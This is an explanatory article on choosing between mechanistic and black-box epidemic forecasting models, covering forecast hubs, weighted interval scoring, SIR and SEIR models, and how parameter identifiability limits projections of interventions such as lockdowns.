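# Choosing between mechanistic and black-box forecasting models for high-stakes health decisions

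## What health forecasts are for and how they are judged

Epidemic forecasts estimate how many people a disease will infect, send to hospital or kill over the coming weeks or months. Health agencies and hospitals use them to decide where to send staff, beds and medicines, and when to advise the public to change its behaviour. There are two broad types of forecasting model. A mechanistic model simulates how the disease passes from person to person. A black-box model usually learns patterns from past data, and its users cannot trace how it turns those data into a forecast. Officials need reasons to rely on one or the other, and past accuracy is only one of them.

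At the start of December 2026, for example, a state health department with four weeks of flu forecasts has to advise hospitals whether to hire temporary nurses and postpone planned operations, and decide whether to recommend public measures such as masks in care homes. The season has started early, and 30 states have high or very high levels of flu-like illness, according to ABC News' *Flu is surging across the US, fueled by shopping and holiday gatherings* (2026). Lauren Ancel Meyers, who directs a flu forecasting centre at the University of Texas, told the reporter that flu is "notoriously hard to predict".

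The national forecast supports Meyers. The *Weekly US Influenza Surveillance Report* (2026) from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) gave a range of 10,900 to 41,400 new hospital admissions for the week ending 12 December. The bottom of that range is below the 11,734 admissions hospitals had already reported for one week in mid-November, according to Gibbs's *Map shows where flu cases are surging ahead of Thanksgiving* (2026). The top is close to the worst week of the previous winter, when admissions passed 40,000, according to CDC's *FluSight 2025-2026 Evaluation* (2026). A department would hire nobody if it planned for the bottom of the range, but would start cancelling operations now if it planned for the top.

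### Forecasts and scenario projections

The staffing decision and the decision on public measures need different kinds of modelling. The biostatistician Evan Ray (2021), in *Predictive Modeling to Support Public Health*, a talk to a CDC workshop, separates three tasks. A nowcast estimates the present state of an epidemic, which late reports obscure. A forecast is an estimate of what will happen. A scenario projection is an estimate of what would happen if certain conditions came about, for example how many cases would occur over six months with low or high vaccination and a more or less transmissible variant. (Usage varies: Rodríguez, Kamarthi and colleagues (2024), in *Machine learning for data-centric epidemic forecasting*, call the first of these last two a "prediction" and use "forecast" for both.)

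To plan staffing, the department needs a forecast of how many patients will arrive, whatever made them ill. To decide whether to recommend masks in care homes, it needs two scenario projections, one with the recommendation and one without, because the difference between them is the recommendation's projected effect. A forecast of 900 admissions doesn't show how many the recommendation would prevent. It also depends on an assumption, often unstated, about what the department will do.

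Forecasts are also easier to check than projections. Researchers can compare a forecast with the outcome within weeks, but they have no outcome to compare with a projection for conditions that never arose. Ray also warns that surveillance data may not be enough to estimate the causal effects on which such a projection depends.

A forecast can be accurate but predict a quantity that doesn't suit the decision. Ray gives the example of an agency allocating a limited supply of oxygen, which would find weekly case counts of little direct use and weekly counts of severe hospital admissions more useful. A hospital deciding whether to expand its capacity needs to know the peak over the next few months, which may fall beyond the end of a four-week forecast.

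### Families of model

A *mechanistic model* consists of equations or rules for the process that produces the data. In the classic version, the modeller divides the population into susceptible, infected and recovered groups, and moves people between them at rates that depend on how many are currently susceptible and infected. Other versions simulate each person separately.

A *statistical model* extrapolates patterns in past data using a fairly simple, explicit formula that doesn't represent transmission. For instance, an autoregressive model computes next week's admissions as a weighted sum of recent weeks' admissions. In a *machine-learning model*, an algorithm derives the relationship between inputs and outcome from past examples, and the result may be a neural network with a great many fitted numbers or a collection of hundreds of decision trees. Ray calls both kinds "phenomenological"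 because they describe associations and leave out the mechanism.

A *hybrid model* combines transmission equations with a machine-learning component. In one arrangement, the machine-learning component learns to correct the systematic errors of a mechanistic model. An *ensemble* combines forecasts from several models, which may be of any of these types.

The boundaries between model families are loose in practice. For its *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation* of flu forecasts, CDC sorted competing models largely by keywords in the teams' descriptions, then consulted the teams. Models described with "SEIR", "compartment" or "renewal" were classed as having a mechanistic component, and those described with "neural" or "random forest" as having a machine-learning component. Models that matched neither list counted as statistical. "Bayesian" was on the machine-learning list, although Bayesian inference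 is a general way of estimating unknown quantities and mechanistic modellers often use it. A transmission model fitted by Bayesian methods could therefore receive both labels. When a study reports that one family beat another, it helps to know who assigned the labels and how.

### Three senses of "black box"

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, uses "black box" to mean either a function too complicated for any human to comprehend, as deep neural networks tend to be, or a proprietary function, which its owner keeps secret. Publishing a secret model lets others inspect it, and it may turn out to be a short formula, but publishing the millions of numbers inside a neural network doesn't make it any easier to follow.

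In a third case, people can read every line of a model and still not understand it as a whole. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) calls a model *decomposable* if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. It calls a model *simulatable* if a person can consider the entire model at once and work through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, 2026) still sorts models by these two properties, along with the openness of the mathematical process. A model can be decomposable without being simulatable. Lipton's examples are unwieldy rule lists and deep decision trees, which may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

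AI can now write forecasting programs. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system that uses a language model to rewrite a program repeatedly, keeps the versions that score well, and sometimes merges the strategies of two earlier programs. The result is ordinary code, so a programmer can inspect and correct any line, but may be unable to predict how the whole program will behave in an unusual week. Large simulations of individual people pose the same difficulty, although they are mechanistic models. A model can therefore be both mechanistic and a black box, since "mechanistic" describes what a model contains and "black box" describes how well people can understand it.

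### How a forecast hub works

Most of the systematic evidence on epidemic forecasts comes from forecast hubs, which are projects that collect forecasts from many teams in one format, combine them and score them against what happened. CDC has run one for flu, now called FluSight, every season since 2013–14 except 2020–21. In mid-November 2026, 36 groups contributed 46 forecasts, according to CDC's *Forecasts of Flu Hospital Admissions* (2026). The groups included university laboratories, California's health department, a unit of CDC and an independent forecaster.

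Each week, hospitals report their flu admissions to a national network. Each team runs its model on the figures and submits a spread of possible values for each state it covers, typically for the current week, whose count is not yet in, and for each of the next three weeks. Aygün and colleagues describe the COVID-19 hub, which has the same structure, as collecting 23 quantiles for each of 52 states and territories. A quantile is a value that the outcome has a stated probability of staying below. The middle quantile is the median, and the other 22 form 11 ranges, from a narrow one that should contain the outcome 10% of the time to a wide one that should contain it 98% of the time. A full four-week submission contains 4,784 numbers.

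CDC adds two forecasts of its own. The FluSight ensemble takes the median of the eligible submissions, so one extreme forecast has little effect on it. The baseline carries last week's value forward. After a week with 11,734 admissions, its median is 11,734 for every week ahead, with a range around that figure based on the noise in past observations. The baseline is deliberately crude, and a team that cannot beat it has added nothing to the latest published count. It is harder to beat when admissions are flat, because last week's number stays nearly right, than when they climb steeply and that number is soon too low.

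Teams forecast from incomplete counts, which change as late reports arrive. On the November page, 30 states had reports from fewer than 80% of their hospitals for the latest week. CDC scores the forecasts against later, fuller counts. For 2023–24, it used the data as they stood on 3 May 2024.

### The weighted interval score

Ray argues that an agency should ideally judge a forecast by the harm that results from acting on it, such as the number of patients who go without oxygen. That harm is hard to calculate and differs with every decision, so hubs instead use general measures of the distance between forecast and outcome. The usual one is the weighted interval score (WIS), which *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2020) set out for the COVID-19 hub. *EpiFlow* (2026), a paper on forecasting from wastewater measurements, calls it the "de facto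 standard" in the field.

The calculation starts with a single range. Let *l* and *u* be its lower and upper ends, *y* the outcome, and α the probability that the range leaves out, so that α = 0.1 for a 90% range. The interval score is the width of the range plus a penalty if the outcome falls outside:

$$IS_\alpha = (u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(l-y,\,0) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(y-u,\,0)$$

The WIS combines the scores of *K* such ranges with the distance between the outcome and the median *m*:

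$$WIS = \frac{1}{K+\tfrac12}\left(\tfrac12\,|y-m| + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\alpha_k}{2}\,IS_{\alpha_k}\right)$$

A lower score is better, and the score is in the same units as the data, here admissions. Suppose a team forecasts a median of 100 admissions with a 90% range of 80 to 130 and submits no other range, so *K* = 1.

- If 120 patients arrive, the median is off by 20, which contributes 10. The outcome lies inside the range, so the interval score is just the width, 50, and its weight of 0.05 turns that into 2.5. The WIS is 12.5 / 1.5, or about 8.3.
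- If 150 arrive, the median is off by 50, which contributes 25. The outcome is 20 above the range, so the interval score is 50 + 20 × 20 = 450, which contributes 22.5. The WIS is 47.5 / 1.5, or about 31.7.

A second team with the same median but a narrower range, 95 to 105, would score 17.0 if 120 patients arrived, twice as bad as the first team's score. If exactly 100 had arrived, the narrower range would have given it the better score, 0.3 against the first team's 1.7. Bracher and colleagues stress that the WIS is a *proper* score, meaning that forecasters have no incentive to report anything other than what they believe. FluSight's main score until the 2018–19 season, which gave credit for near misses, was not proper.

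Forecasting hubs calculate the weighted interval score (WIS) from 11 ranges, and *A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models* (2026) keeps the same 11 levels and weights. Choosing any score means judging which errors matter. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts of hospital beds, one centred on 60 and the other, somewhat narrower, on 80, when the true need is 190. The first does better on the older logarithmic score, which depends only on the probability given to the exact outcome, because its wider spread made 190 slightly less implausible. The second does better on the WIS, where lower is better, by 87.8 to 103.9, because its values were closer to the truth. A hospital that prepared for the upper end of each forecast would have had 118 beds under the first and 128 under the second, so the WIS gives the more sensible ranking for this purpose.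 However, the WIS gives the same penalty whether the outcome is 20 beds above a range or 20 below it, although a hospital is usually worse off with 20 beds too few than 20 too many.

### Relative WIS and coverage

A WIS of 8.3 means little by itself, because larger states have larger counts and therefore larger errors. Evaluators divide it by the score of a reference forecast to get the *relative WIS*, and a value below 1 means the forecast did better than the reference. Suppose last week's count was 90 and the baseline's 90% range ran from 60 to 120. The baseline would score 12 when 120 patients arrived and 42 when 150 did. The team's ratios are 0.69 and 0.75, and their geometric mean, about 0.72, is its relative WIS over the two weeks.

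CDC takes logarithms of the counts before it scores forecasts, so that large states do not dominate the results. On that scale, a forecast of 10 when 20 patients arrive scores about as badly as a forecast of 1,000 when 2,000 arrive. This makes the comparison between models fair, though a planner who has to find beds may care more about the 1,000 patients the second forecast missed. Studies also calculate relative WIS in different ways. *EpiFlow* compares every pair of models and averages the ratios, and its reference is an autoregressive statistical model rather than last week's value. A relative WIS of 0.8 in one study is therefore not comparable to 0.8 in another unless both used the same reference and the same scale.

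*Coverage* is the share of outcomes that fall inside a stated range. It should be about 90% for a 90% range. Much lower coverage means the forecaster was overconfident, and much higher coverage means the ranges were wider than necessary. A range from zero to a million would cover everything but be useless, so CDC reports coverage alongside the relative WIS. Average coverage over a season can also hide failures in the weeks that matter most. Epidemics often peak in many states at about the same time, so a model with good coverage over the whole winter may still give ranges that miss the outcome in most states during the peak week.

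The department also has to weigh interpretability, data needs and scalability, which none of these scores measures. Rudin holds that the definition of interpretability depends on the field. For an epidemic forecast, it means officials can trace the numbers to quantities someone could check, such as how many people each case infects, and can see what would change the result. Data needs are the length of history, the kinds of data and the quality of reporting that a model requires for usable forecasts. Scalability is how fast computing time and expert labour grow as an agency adds places, diseases and more frequent updates.

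## How mechanistic models forecast, and when their parameters can be trusted

The parameters of a mechanistic model represent real quantities, such as how many days a patient stays infectious. But modellers usually estimate some of them from the same case counts they are trying to forecast, and early in an epidemic very different values can fit those counts equally well. Two models may then give similar forecasts of next week's cases but different predictions of whether a lockdown will work.

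### The susceptible-infectious-recovered model

The standard mechanistic model, with its susceptible (*S*), infectious (*I*) and recovered (*R*) groups, dates from the early twentieth century. Its equations give the speed at which each group grows or shrinks in a population of *N* people:

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = -\frac{\beta S I}{N}, \qquad \frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{\beta S I}{N} - \gamma I, \qquad \frac{dR}{dt} = \gamma I$$

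The transmission rate β is the number of people an infectious person would infect per day if everyone they met were susceptible. Only a fraction *S*/*N* of the population is susceptible, so *I* infectious people cause β*SI*/*N* new infections a day. The recovery rate γ is the fraction of infectious people who stop being infectious each day, so the average infectious period is 1/γ days. In a fully susceptible population, an infectious person therefore infects β/γ people on average, which is the basic reproduction number, R0.

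At the start almost everyone is susceptible, and the number of infectious people grows at a rate of β − γ per day. Growth slows as the susceptible group shrinks. It stops when *S*/*N* falls to 1/R0, because each infectious person then infects one other on average. After that the epidemic declines.

Some of the assumptions in these equations are easy to overlook: everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, people recover at the same rate however long they have been ill, and nobody catches the disease twice.

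### Latency, age groups and reporting delays

With many diseases, a newly infected person cannot infect others for some days. The SEIR model represents this with an exposed group, *E*, between *S* and *I*. People leave *E* at a rate κ, so the latent period averages 1/κ days. R0 is still β/γ, but each round of infection takes longer, so the epidemic grows more slowly for the same R0.

To represent age groups, modellers replace the single transmission rate with a table of contacts. Let *c<sub>ij</sub>* be the number of people in group *j* whom a member of group *i* meets in a day, and *q* the chance that a contact with an infectious person passes on the disease. Each susceptible member of group *i* then catches it at the rate

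$$\lambda_i = q \sum_j c_{ij}\,\frac{I_j}{N_j}$$

When a model has separate contact rates for different age groups, a modeller can represent a school closure by reducing the contacts among children and leaving the others unchanged. With one transmission rate for everybody, they would have to guess how the closure changes the average rate.

The equations so far describe infections, which no agency observes directly. Reports lag infections by days or weeks and miss many of them. *Limits of epidemic prediction using SIR models* (Melikechi, Young and colleagues, 2021) calculates the expected number of reports on a given day from the infections on all earlier days. It multiplies each earlier day's infections by the probability that a report, if there is one, comes after that delay. It then adds the results and multiplies the sum by the share of infections that are ever reported.

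*Physics-informed deep learning for infectious disease forecasting* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combines a neural network with a COVID-19 model for California taken from earlier work. The model's equations can also run without the network. They track nine quantities, including diagnosed cases and deaths that the state has not yet reported. The modellers fixed the latent and infectious periods in advance at four days each, and the average reporting delay at one day for cases and ten for deaths. They also fixed the chance that an infection outside hospital appears as a case at 50%. They estimated only three quantities from the data: a transmission rate that varies over time, the probability that an infection leads to hospital, and the probability that a hospital patient dies.

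Researchers can measure most of these parameters, at least in principle, without looking at the epidemic curve.

| Parameter | Real quantity | Independent measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Transmission rate, β | Contacts per day, times the chance of infection per contact | Contact diaries, and studies of how often a patient infects other members of the household |
| Recovery rate, γ | 1 / infectious period | Repeated swabs tested for live virus, and contact-tracing records of when patients infected others |
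| Rate of leaving the exposed group, κ | 1 / latent period | Repeated tests of people with a known date of exposure |
| Reporting share | Share of infections that reach the official count | Antibody surveys of a random sample, compared with reported cases |
| Reporting delay | Days from infection or first symptoms to the report | Patient records that contain both dates |

These measurements can also be misleading. A swab can show live virus in a patient who has been alone in a bedroom for a week, but Melikechi and colleagues point out that 1/γ is the time until a person recovers or goes into quarantine. The effective infectious period can therefore be shorter than the biological one, and it can change when people become more careful.

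### Renewal equations and agent-based models

A *renewal equation* has no compartments. It computes today's new infections, *i<sub>t</sub>*, from those of earlier days:

$$i_t = R_t \sum_{s \ge 1} w_s\, i_{t-s}$$

Here *w<sub>s</sub>* is the share of a person's onward infections that happen *s* days after their own, which contact tracers can estimate by working out who infected whom. If every onward infection happened exactly five days later, today's infections would equal Rt times the number five days ago. Modellers estimate Rt from recent counts, then forecast by assuming how it will change, often that it will stay near its latest value. The equation doesn't include the causes of changes in Rt, so to project the effect of closing schools, modellers need a separate estimate of how closures affect Rt.

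An *agent-based model* simulates individual people, each with an age, a household and perhaps a school or workplace, and uses random draws to determine who infects whom on each simulated day. Because chance produces a different epidemic on every run, modellers run it many times and use the spread of results as the forecast. They can test rules that compartmental models represent only crudely, such as sending one class home when a pupil tests positive. However, an agent-based model requires much more computing time and many more parameters, often not all of them measured directly.

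### A worked forecast

If 1,000 people in a city of 1,000,000 are infectious and the rest are susceptible, a transmission rate of 0.3 per day leads to about 300 new infections on the first day. At a recovery rate of 0.2 per day, people stay infectious for five days on average, so 200 of the original 1,000 recover that day. The number of infectious people rises by about 100, or 10%. R0 is 0.3 / 0.2 = 1.5.

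If nothing changes, the equations give 3,980 infectious people after two weeks and 14,600 after four. The number peaks at about 64,000, by which time a third of the city has caught the disease. For the final total there is a shortcut, which Case, Young and Hébert-Dufresne (2023), in *Accurately summarizing an outbreak using epidemiological models takes time*, give in a more general form. When almost everyone starts out susceptible, the share *z* of people who eventually catch the disease satisfies

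$$z = 1 - e^{-R_0 z}$$

The term on the right, $e^{-R_0 z}$, is the probability that a person escapes infection for the whole epidemic. With $R_0$ at 1.5, the solution is $z = 0.58$, meaning that 58% of the city is infected.

Suppose the city cuts contacts by 40% on the first day. The transmission rate falls to 0.18 and the reproduction number to 0.9. The 1,000 infectious people cause about 180 new infections a day while 200 recover, so the number of infectious people falls by 2% a day, to about 560 after four weeks. If the city keeps the restrictions until the disease dies out, only about 1% of its people catch it.

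### Fitting the model to case counts

The city's parameters were given. A modeller in a real epidemic has to estimate them, often by Bayesian inference. The *prior* is a statement of which values are plausible before the data arrive. Case and colleagues, for example, treated every recovery rate from 0.05 to 0.85 per day as equally likely, which allows infectious periods from a little over one day to 20 days. The *likelihood* is the probability of the observed counts under a given set of values. It is high for values that lead to a curve close to the reported one, and how quickly it drops for other values depends on how noisy the modeller believes the reports to be. Multiplying the two gives the *posterior*, the plausibility of each set of values once the data are in:

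$$P(\beta, \gamma \mid \text{data}) \;\propto\; P(\text{data} \mid \beta, \gamma)\; P(\beta, \gamma)$$

A computer then draws thousands of parameter sets from the posterior, runs the equations forward from each, and adds reporting noise. The middle 90% of the resulting curves form the forecast's 90% range. A wide range can come from noise in the reports or from parameters that the data leave uncertain. Which of these caused it may not matter much for next week's staffing, but it matters a great deal for choosing an intervention.

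### Two epidemics with the same early curve

Suppose the same city has 1,000 infectious people, but the transmission rate is 0.2 and the recovery rate is 0.1, so people stay infectious for ten days instead of five. The number of infectious people still grows by 10% a day, because 0.2 − 0.1 equals 0.3 − 0.2.

| | Five-day infectious period | Ten-day infectious period |
|---|---|---|
| Infectious after 2 weeks, no action | 3,980 | 4,020 |
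| Infectious after 4 weeks, no action | 14,600 | 15,600 |
| R0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Peak number infectious, no action | 64,000 | 154,000 |
| Eventually infected, no action | 58% | 80% |
| Reproduction number after a 40% cut in contacts | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Infectious 4 weeks after the cut | 560 | 1,730 |
| Eventually infected if the cut stays | 1% | 32% |

After two weeks the two curves differ by 1%, which is too little for any surveillance system to detect. Yet the same restrictions end one epidemic and only slow the other, because cutting contacts lowers only the transmission rate. If that rate is 0.3, a 40% cut lowers the daily growth rate by 0.12, which is enough to turn growth of 0.10 into decline. The same cut lowers growth by only 0.08 if the transmission rate is 0.2.

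One early difference between the two is that 1,000 infectious people cause 300 new infections a day in the five-day version and 200 in the ten-day version. An agency could use this to tell the versions apart only if it knew how many people were infectious. It usually doesn't, and 300 new infections a day could also come from 1,500 infectious people in the ten-day version.

A modeller who began by thinking the two versions equally likely would still think so after two weeks of ordinary case reports. The posterior would include both, so the forecast for a 40% cut would range from steady decline to steady growth, which correctly reflects the uncertainty. A fitting program that returns only the single best set of values is dangerous because small accidents of reporting determine which set that is.

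Melikechi and colleagues show how large the effect can be by simulating an epidemic in a population of ten million with a true R0 of 3. They added noise to the daily infections and estimated the transmission and recovery rates by maximum likelihood (the values that make the data most probable, with no prior), repeating this 1,000 times. The difference between the two estimated rates was nearly constant, but the estimates of R0 ranged from 1.88 to 5.01, even though each simulated data set continued until more than half the population had caught the disease.

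They also calculated how often a statistical test would distinguish two points on that line. Sixty days into the epidemic, with every infection detected and 20% noise, a test has only a 50% chance of distinguishing the true values from a pair that differs by about 0.045 in both rates. With their numbers, a modeller could mistake an R0 of 3 for one of about 2.2 or 6.7, and so either underestimate total infections by over 5% of the population or overestimate them by nearly 10%.

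### Measuring the infectious period separately

The case counts do pin down the growth rate, and in the basic model the growth rate and the infectious period together determine R0:

$$R_0 = 1 + (\text{growth rate}) \times (\text{infectious period})$$

With a growth rate of 0.1 a day, an infectious period of five days gives an R0 of 1.5, and ten days gives an R0 of 2. Cutting contacts by 40% leaves 60% of R0, so the epidemic shrinks if R0 is below 1.67, which means an infectious period shorter than about 6.7 days. The argument over the city's restrictions therefore depends on the length of the infectious period, which nobody can determine from the epidemic curve.

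Suppose contact tracers follow a few dozen patients and conclude that the average infectious period is between four and six days. R0 then lies between 1.4 and 1.6, and the cut brings it to between 0.84 and 0.96, which rules out the ten-day version. In a Bayesian fit, the tracers' result becomes the prior for the recovery rate. A vaguer result, say five to nine days, would leave the question open, and counting more cases in the city would not settle it. Melikechi and colleagues also recommend taking the recovery rate from outside the case data, because it depends mainly on the pathogen, whereas the transmission rate depends on how many people patients meet. The advice is sound as long as the measurement comes from the same disease under similar conditions, since a new variant or a new habit of isolating early would make an old figure wrong.

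### Under-reporting

An unknown reporting share creates a similar ambiguity. If the share stays constant, reported cases grow at the same rate as infections, and only the size of the epidemic is uncertain. That size matters once many people are immune. Suppose the city has reported 40,000 cases. If half of all infections are reported, 80,000 people have had the disease and most of the epidemic is still to come. If only one in ten is reported, 400,000 people have had it, and an epidemic with an R0 of 1.5 is already past its peak. When the reported curve begins to flatten, a modeller can attribute this to immunity and a low reporting share, or to more cautious behaviour and a high one. An antibody survey would distinguish between these explanations by estimating how many people have been infected.

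This happened in the first outbreak of COVID-19. Roda and colleagues fitted standard models to the confirmed cases in Wuhan. According to the summary in *From apparent to true*, they found that different combinations of reporting share and transmission rate matched the counts equally well but gave very different predictions. *Structural Identifiability and Observability of Compartmental Models of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020) gives this as the main reason forecasts for Wuhan varied so widely, at a time when press coverage of conflicting results was making epidemic models in general look unreliable.

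In an extreme example, Melikechi and colleagues fitted the basic model nine times to New York City's first two weeks of cases, from 29 February to 14 March 2020, assuming a different reporting share each time. The best fit had an R0 of 1.03 with 1% reporting and 3.58 with 25%. At 1% reporting, the fitted recovery rate was 19 per day, which is an infectious period of about 76 minutes. The period was still under six hours at 5% and reached a believable four days only at 25%. But the transmission rate minus the recovery rate was between 0.59 and 0.66 per day in all nine fits, so the counts determined the growth rate but almost nothing else. Reported cases also depend on the reporting share multiplied by the transmission rate, so a very high transmission rate could offset a tiny reporting share in the fit.

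### Structural and practical identifiability

A parameter is *structurally identifiable* if perfect data from a correct model would be consistent with only one value of it. It is *practically identifiable* if the available data, which are noisy and stop today, narrow it down to a useful range. If the reporting share is known, the basic model's parameters are structurally identifiable even before the peak, because perfect counts would reveal the difference between 3,980 and 4,020 infectious people. They are not yet practically identifiable, because that difference is far too small to see in real data.

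Some models also fail the structural test. If two infectious groups play interchangeable roles in a model, you can't determine how transmission divides between them from case counts, however many you have. Solving a structural problem like this requires a different kind of data or a simpler model, whereas more data of the same kind can solve a practical problem.

*Investigating and forecasting infectious disease dynamics using epidemiological and molecular surveillance data* (Chowell and Skums, 2024) recommends a routine that includes both checks. The modeller tests structural identifiability, fits the model and examines the fit, then tests practical identifiability. If a step fails, the modeller goes back for more data or a different model, and issues a forecast only after every step succeeds. Few modellers seem to work this way, since only about 5% of the recent papers on epidemic modelling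 and parameter estimation that Chowell and Skums counted included identifiability at all.

One obstacle has been the lack of a common scale. Karami, Smirnova and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter uncertainty in dynamical models*, propose an index that depends only on the upper and lower ends, *U* and *L*, of a parameter's 95% interval:

$$PII = \log_{10}\left(\frac{U}{L}\right)$$

A value of 1 means that the upper end is ten times the lower, for example an infectious period between 2 and 20 days. They call a parameter tightly constrained when this value is below 0.1, which means the upper end is less than about a quarter above the lower. To test this measure, they simulated epidemics with known parameters, fitted models to the first 20 days, the first 30 days and so on, and repeated each experiment 500 times.

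In the SEIR model with all three rates unknown, the intervals for the latent and recovery rates often spanned a factor of ten or more until the data included the later part of the epidemic, and they became tight only near its end. By then, officials have already made the decisions that depend on these estimates. Karami and colleagues improved the estimates substantially, without waiting for later data, by adding the number of people currently infectious and the number recovered.

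Case and colleagues used simulated outbreaks to test which quantities a modeller learns soonest, measuring how much more probable the true value of each became once the data were in. By the time of the peak, the true values of the growth rate, peak date and peak height were each, on average, over 20 times as probable as under the prior. The true values of R0 and the final size of the outbreak gained much less, hardly more than those of the individual parameters. Extra testing that raised the number of observations before the peak from 10 to 40 barely changed the result, because all 40 came from the same period of exponential growth.

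They conclude that the basic model is better at forecasting the near future than at estimating the mechanisms that produce it. This is fairly good news for a hospital arranging nurses, but worse for a health department choosing between restrictions, because parameter sets that fit the data equally well predict different effects from the same measure. They also found that small, slow outbreaks provide the least information, so a measure's effect is harder to estimate when it works well.

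### Identifiability in two national COVID-19 epidemics

More detailed models have the same problem. In *Lack of practical identifiability may hamper reliable predictions in COVID-19 epidemic models* (2020), Gallo, Frasca and colleagues fitted a nine-compartment model to Italy's first wave. Official data covered four of the compartments: people isolating at home, people in hospital, detected recoveries and deaths. The other five, including infected people without symptoms, were not observed. Gallo and colleagues fitted the model twice, with different allowed ranges for the parameters, and both fits matched all four data series equally well.

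The official data gave no reason to prefer either of two fits. In one, 12% of newly infected people never developed symptoms, and the number of undetected infected people without symptoms stayed close to zero throughout. In the other, about 45% never developed symptoms, and the number of undetected infected people without symptoms reached 25,343 on day 26. A government that believed the first fit would concentrate on finding people who were ill, while one that believed the second would want to test people who felt well.

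Gallo and colleagues also proved that measuring one more compartment, or fixing one parameter from medical knowledge, can never make the parameters harder to identify. In the 2022 journal version, they caution that such medical knowledge may be difficult or impossible to get. They also show that the hidden compartments need a separate check, because in some settings of a smaller model the data constrain the parameters well, yet the number of people without symptoms is still very sensitive to the remaining error.

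Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) asked in *Predictability* whether anyone could have known that Spain's first lockdown would work. They added a confined group to the basic model. Susceptible people enter it at a rate *q* and leave it at a rate *p*, and the lockdown ends the epidemic only if R0 × *p*/(*p* + *q*) is below 1. Otherwise, growth slows for a while, then becomes exponential again at a lower rate. The case curve bends either way, so a bend doesn't show that the lockdown will end the epidemic.

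The model was fitted by Bayesian inference to Spanish data up to 29 March 2020, two weeks into the lockdown. It reproduced the past well, but its 95% range for the future included both a flattening curve and continued exponential growth, and only 26% of the posterior led to a peak. The peak came around 18 April. Spain had closed all non-essential businesses on 30 March, the day after the last data point, and the forecast described an epidemic without that closure, so the peak doesn't show that the 26% was wrong. Even with data up to 9 May, three weeks after the peak, the estimated date by which active cases would fall below 1,000 was uncertain by about three months.

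Castro and colleagues then repeated the pre-peak fit with error-free data generated from the model itself, using parameters under which the lockdown fails. The possible curves still varied widely, and the lockdown succeeded in 3% of them. They argue that better data therefore cannot make medium-term forecasts precise. That goes a little further than the experiment shows, because the fit used only case data and broad priors. Someone who knew the recovery rate from patient studies would start with a narrower range of curves. Either way, their main advice holds that modellers should publish the probabilities of different outcomes rather than a single curve.

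### Letting an algorithm simplify the model

If the data cannot support all of a model's parameters, one response is to remove some. Tan and Eisenberg (2025), in *LASSO-ODE*, automate this with a method from statistics called the LASSO. The fitting procedure minimises the squared distance between the model's curve ŷ and the reported one *y*, plus a penalty on the size of the parameters that the modeller is willing to lose:

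$$\sum_t \big(\hat{y}(t) - y(t)\big)^2 + \lambda \sum_j |\theta_j|$$

A parameter that does little to improve the fit shrinks to zero, which removes its part of the model. To choose the penalty's strength, λ, Tan and Eisenberg repeatedly cut the time series at a random point, fit the model to the data before the cut, and test it on the data after.

They first tested the method on simulated epidemics. When they fitted a model with both waterborne and person-to-person transmission to data with only person-to-person transmission, the estimated waterborne rate shrank to about zero and the other estimates clustered near their true values. Without the penalty, the estimates lay along a line, much as in the simulations by Melikechi and colleagues. When they fitted two rival models together, the correct one received 90% of the weight. They then applied the method to weekly cholera counts from Angola's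 2006 epidemic. It discarded an irrelevant model that had no water route, and estimated transmission rates of about 3.0 through water, less than 0.4 from people with symptoms and about 0.2 from people without symptoms.

Doctors would expect cholera to spread through water, so the result is reassuring, but the case counts alone don't prove that it did. The penalty works like a prior belief that each optional part of the model is absent, and it favours the simplest explanation whether or not that explanation is true. When Tan and Eisenberg generated data from a model with two interchangeable infectious groups, the method selected a simpler model that fitted just as well. They say that no method can recover all the original parameters from data that don't contain enough information to determine them. An official deciding whether to pay for clean water would still want the wells tested.

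### Good fits with misleading parameters

The difficulties so far arise even when the model's equations are right, but in practice the equations are never entirely right. *Stochasticity and Practical Identifiability in Epidemic Models* (2025) lists misspecification, a mismatch between model and reality, alongside noise as something a practical test has to deal with. As Tan and Eisenberg describe, the fitting algorithm adjusts a parameter in whatever way brings the curve closer to the data, regardless of what the parameter stands for. If the model omits something that shaped the data, the estimate of another parameter absorbs the missing effect and no longer measures only what the parameter's name implies.

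Return to the city, where infections grow by 10% a day and contact tracers have correctly measured an infectious period of five days. This time the disease also has a latent period of four days, which the modeller leaves out. Fitting the basic model gives a transmission rate of 0.3 and an R0 of 1.5, as before, and the early curve fits perfectly. With a latent period, however, the relation between growth and R0 is

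$$R_0 = (1 + 0.1 \times 4)(1 + 0.1 \times 5) = 2.1$$

and the true transmission rate is 0.42. The modeller tells the city that a 40% cut in contacts will bring the reproduction number down to 0.9. In fact it comes down to 1.26, and infections go on rising by almost 3% a day. Here the independent measurement was accurate and the estimate of the transmission rate could have been very precise. The fitted value of 0.3 was just the number that reproduces the growth rate in a model with no latent period.

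Changes in testing distort parameters in a similar way. Suppose true infections grow by 5% a day while a testing campaign doubles the reporting share over two weeks. Reported cases then grow by about 10% a day. A model with a fixed reporting share, like the 50% in the California model, can fit the extra growth only by raising the transmission rate. With a five-day infectious period, the estimated R0 is 1.5 instead of the true 1.25. A similar distortion probably affected the New York fits, where growth of 0.6 a day meant that cases doubled roughly every 28 hours. Melikechi and colleagues note that the city was expanding its testing at the time.

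A narrow interval can still miss the true value. Karami and colleagues found that this sometimes happened when data series were short and reports were noisy, even when the model's equations were correct. They therefore recommend reporting both the width of the intervals and how often they contain the true value in simulations. But these simulations assume that the model's equations are correct, so they cannot reveal that the model is missing a latent period.

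Modellers are more likely to catch the error if they compare the fit with evidence they didn't use to produce it. An infectious period of 76 minutes is an obvious warning. Less obvious errors may show up when the modeller compares the infections implied by the fit with an antibody survey, or refits the model every week and finds that a supposedly constant recovery rate keeps drifting. The most direct test comes when contacts appear to have fallen by 40%. If the model predicted that infections would fall by 2% a day but they are still rising two or three weeks later, after allowing for reporting delays, either people reduced their contacts less than assumed or the parameters never represented the quantities they are named after.

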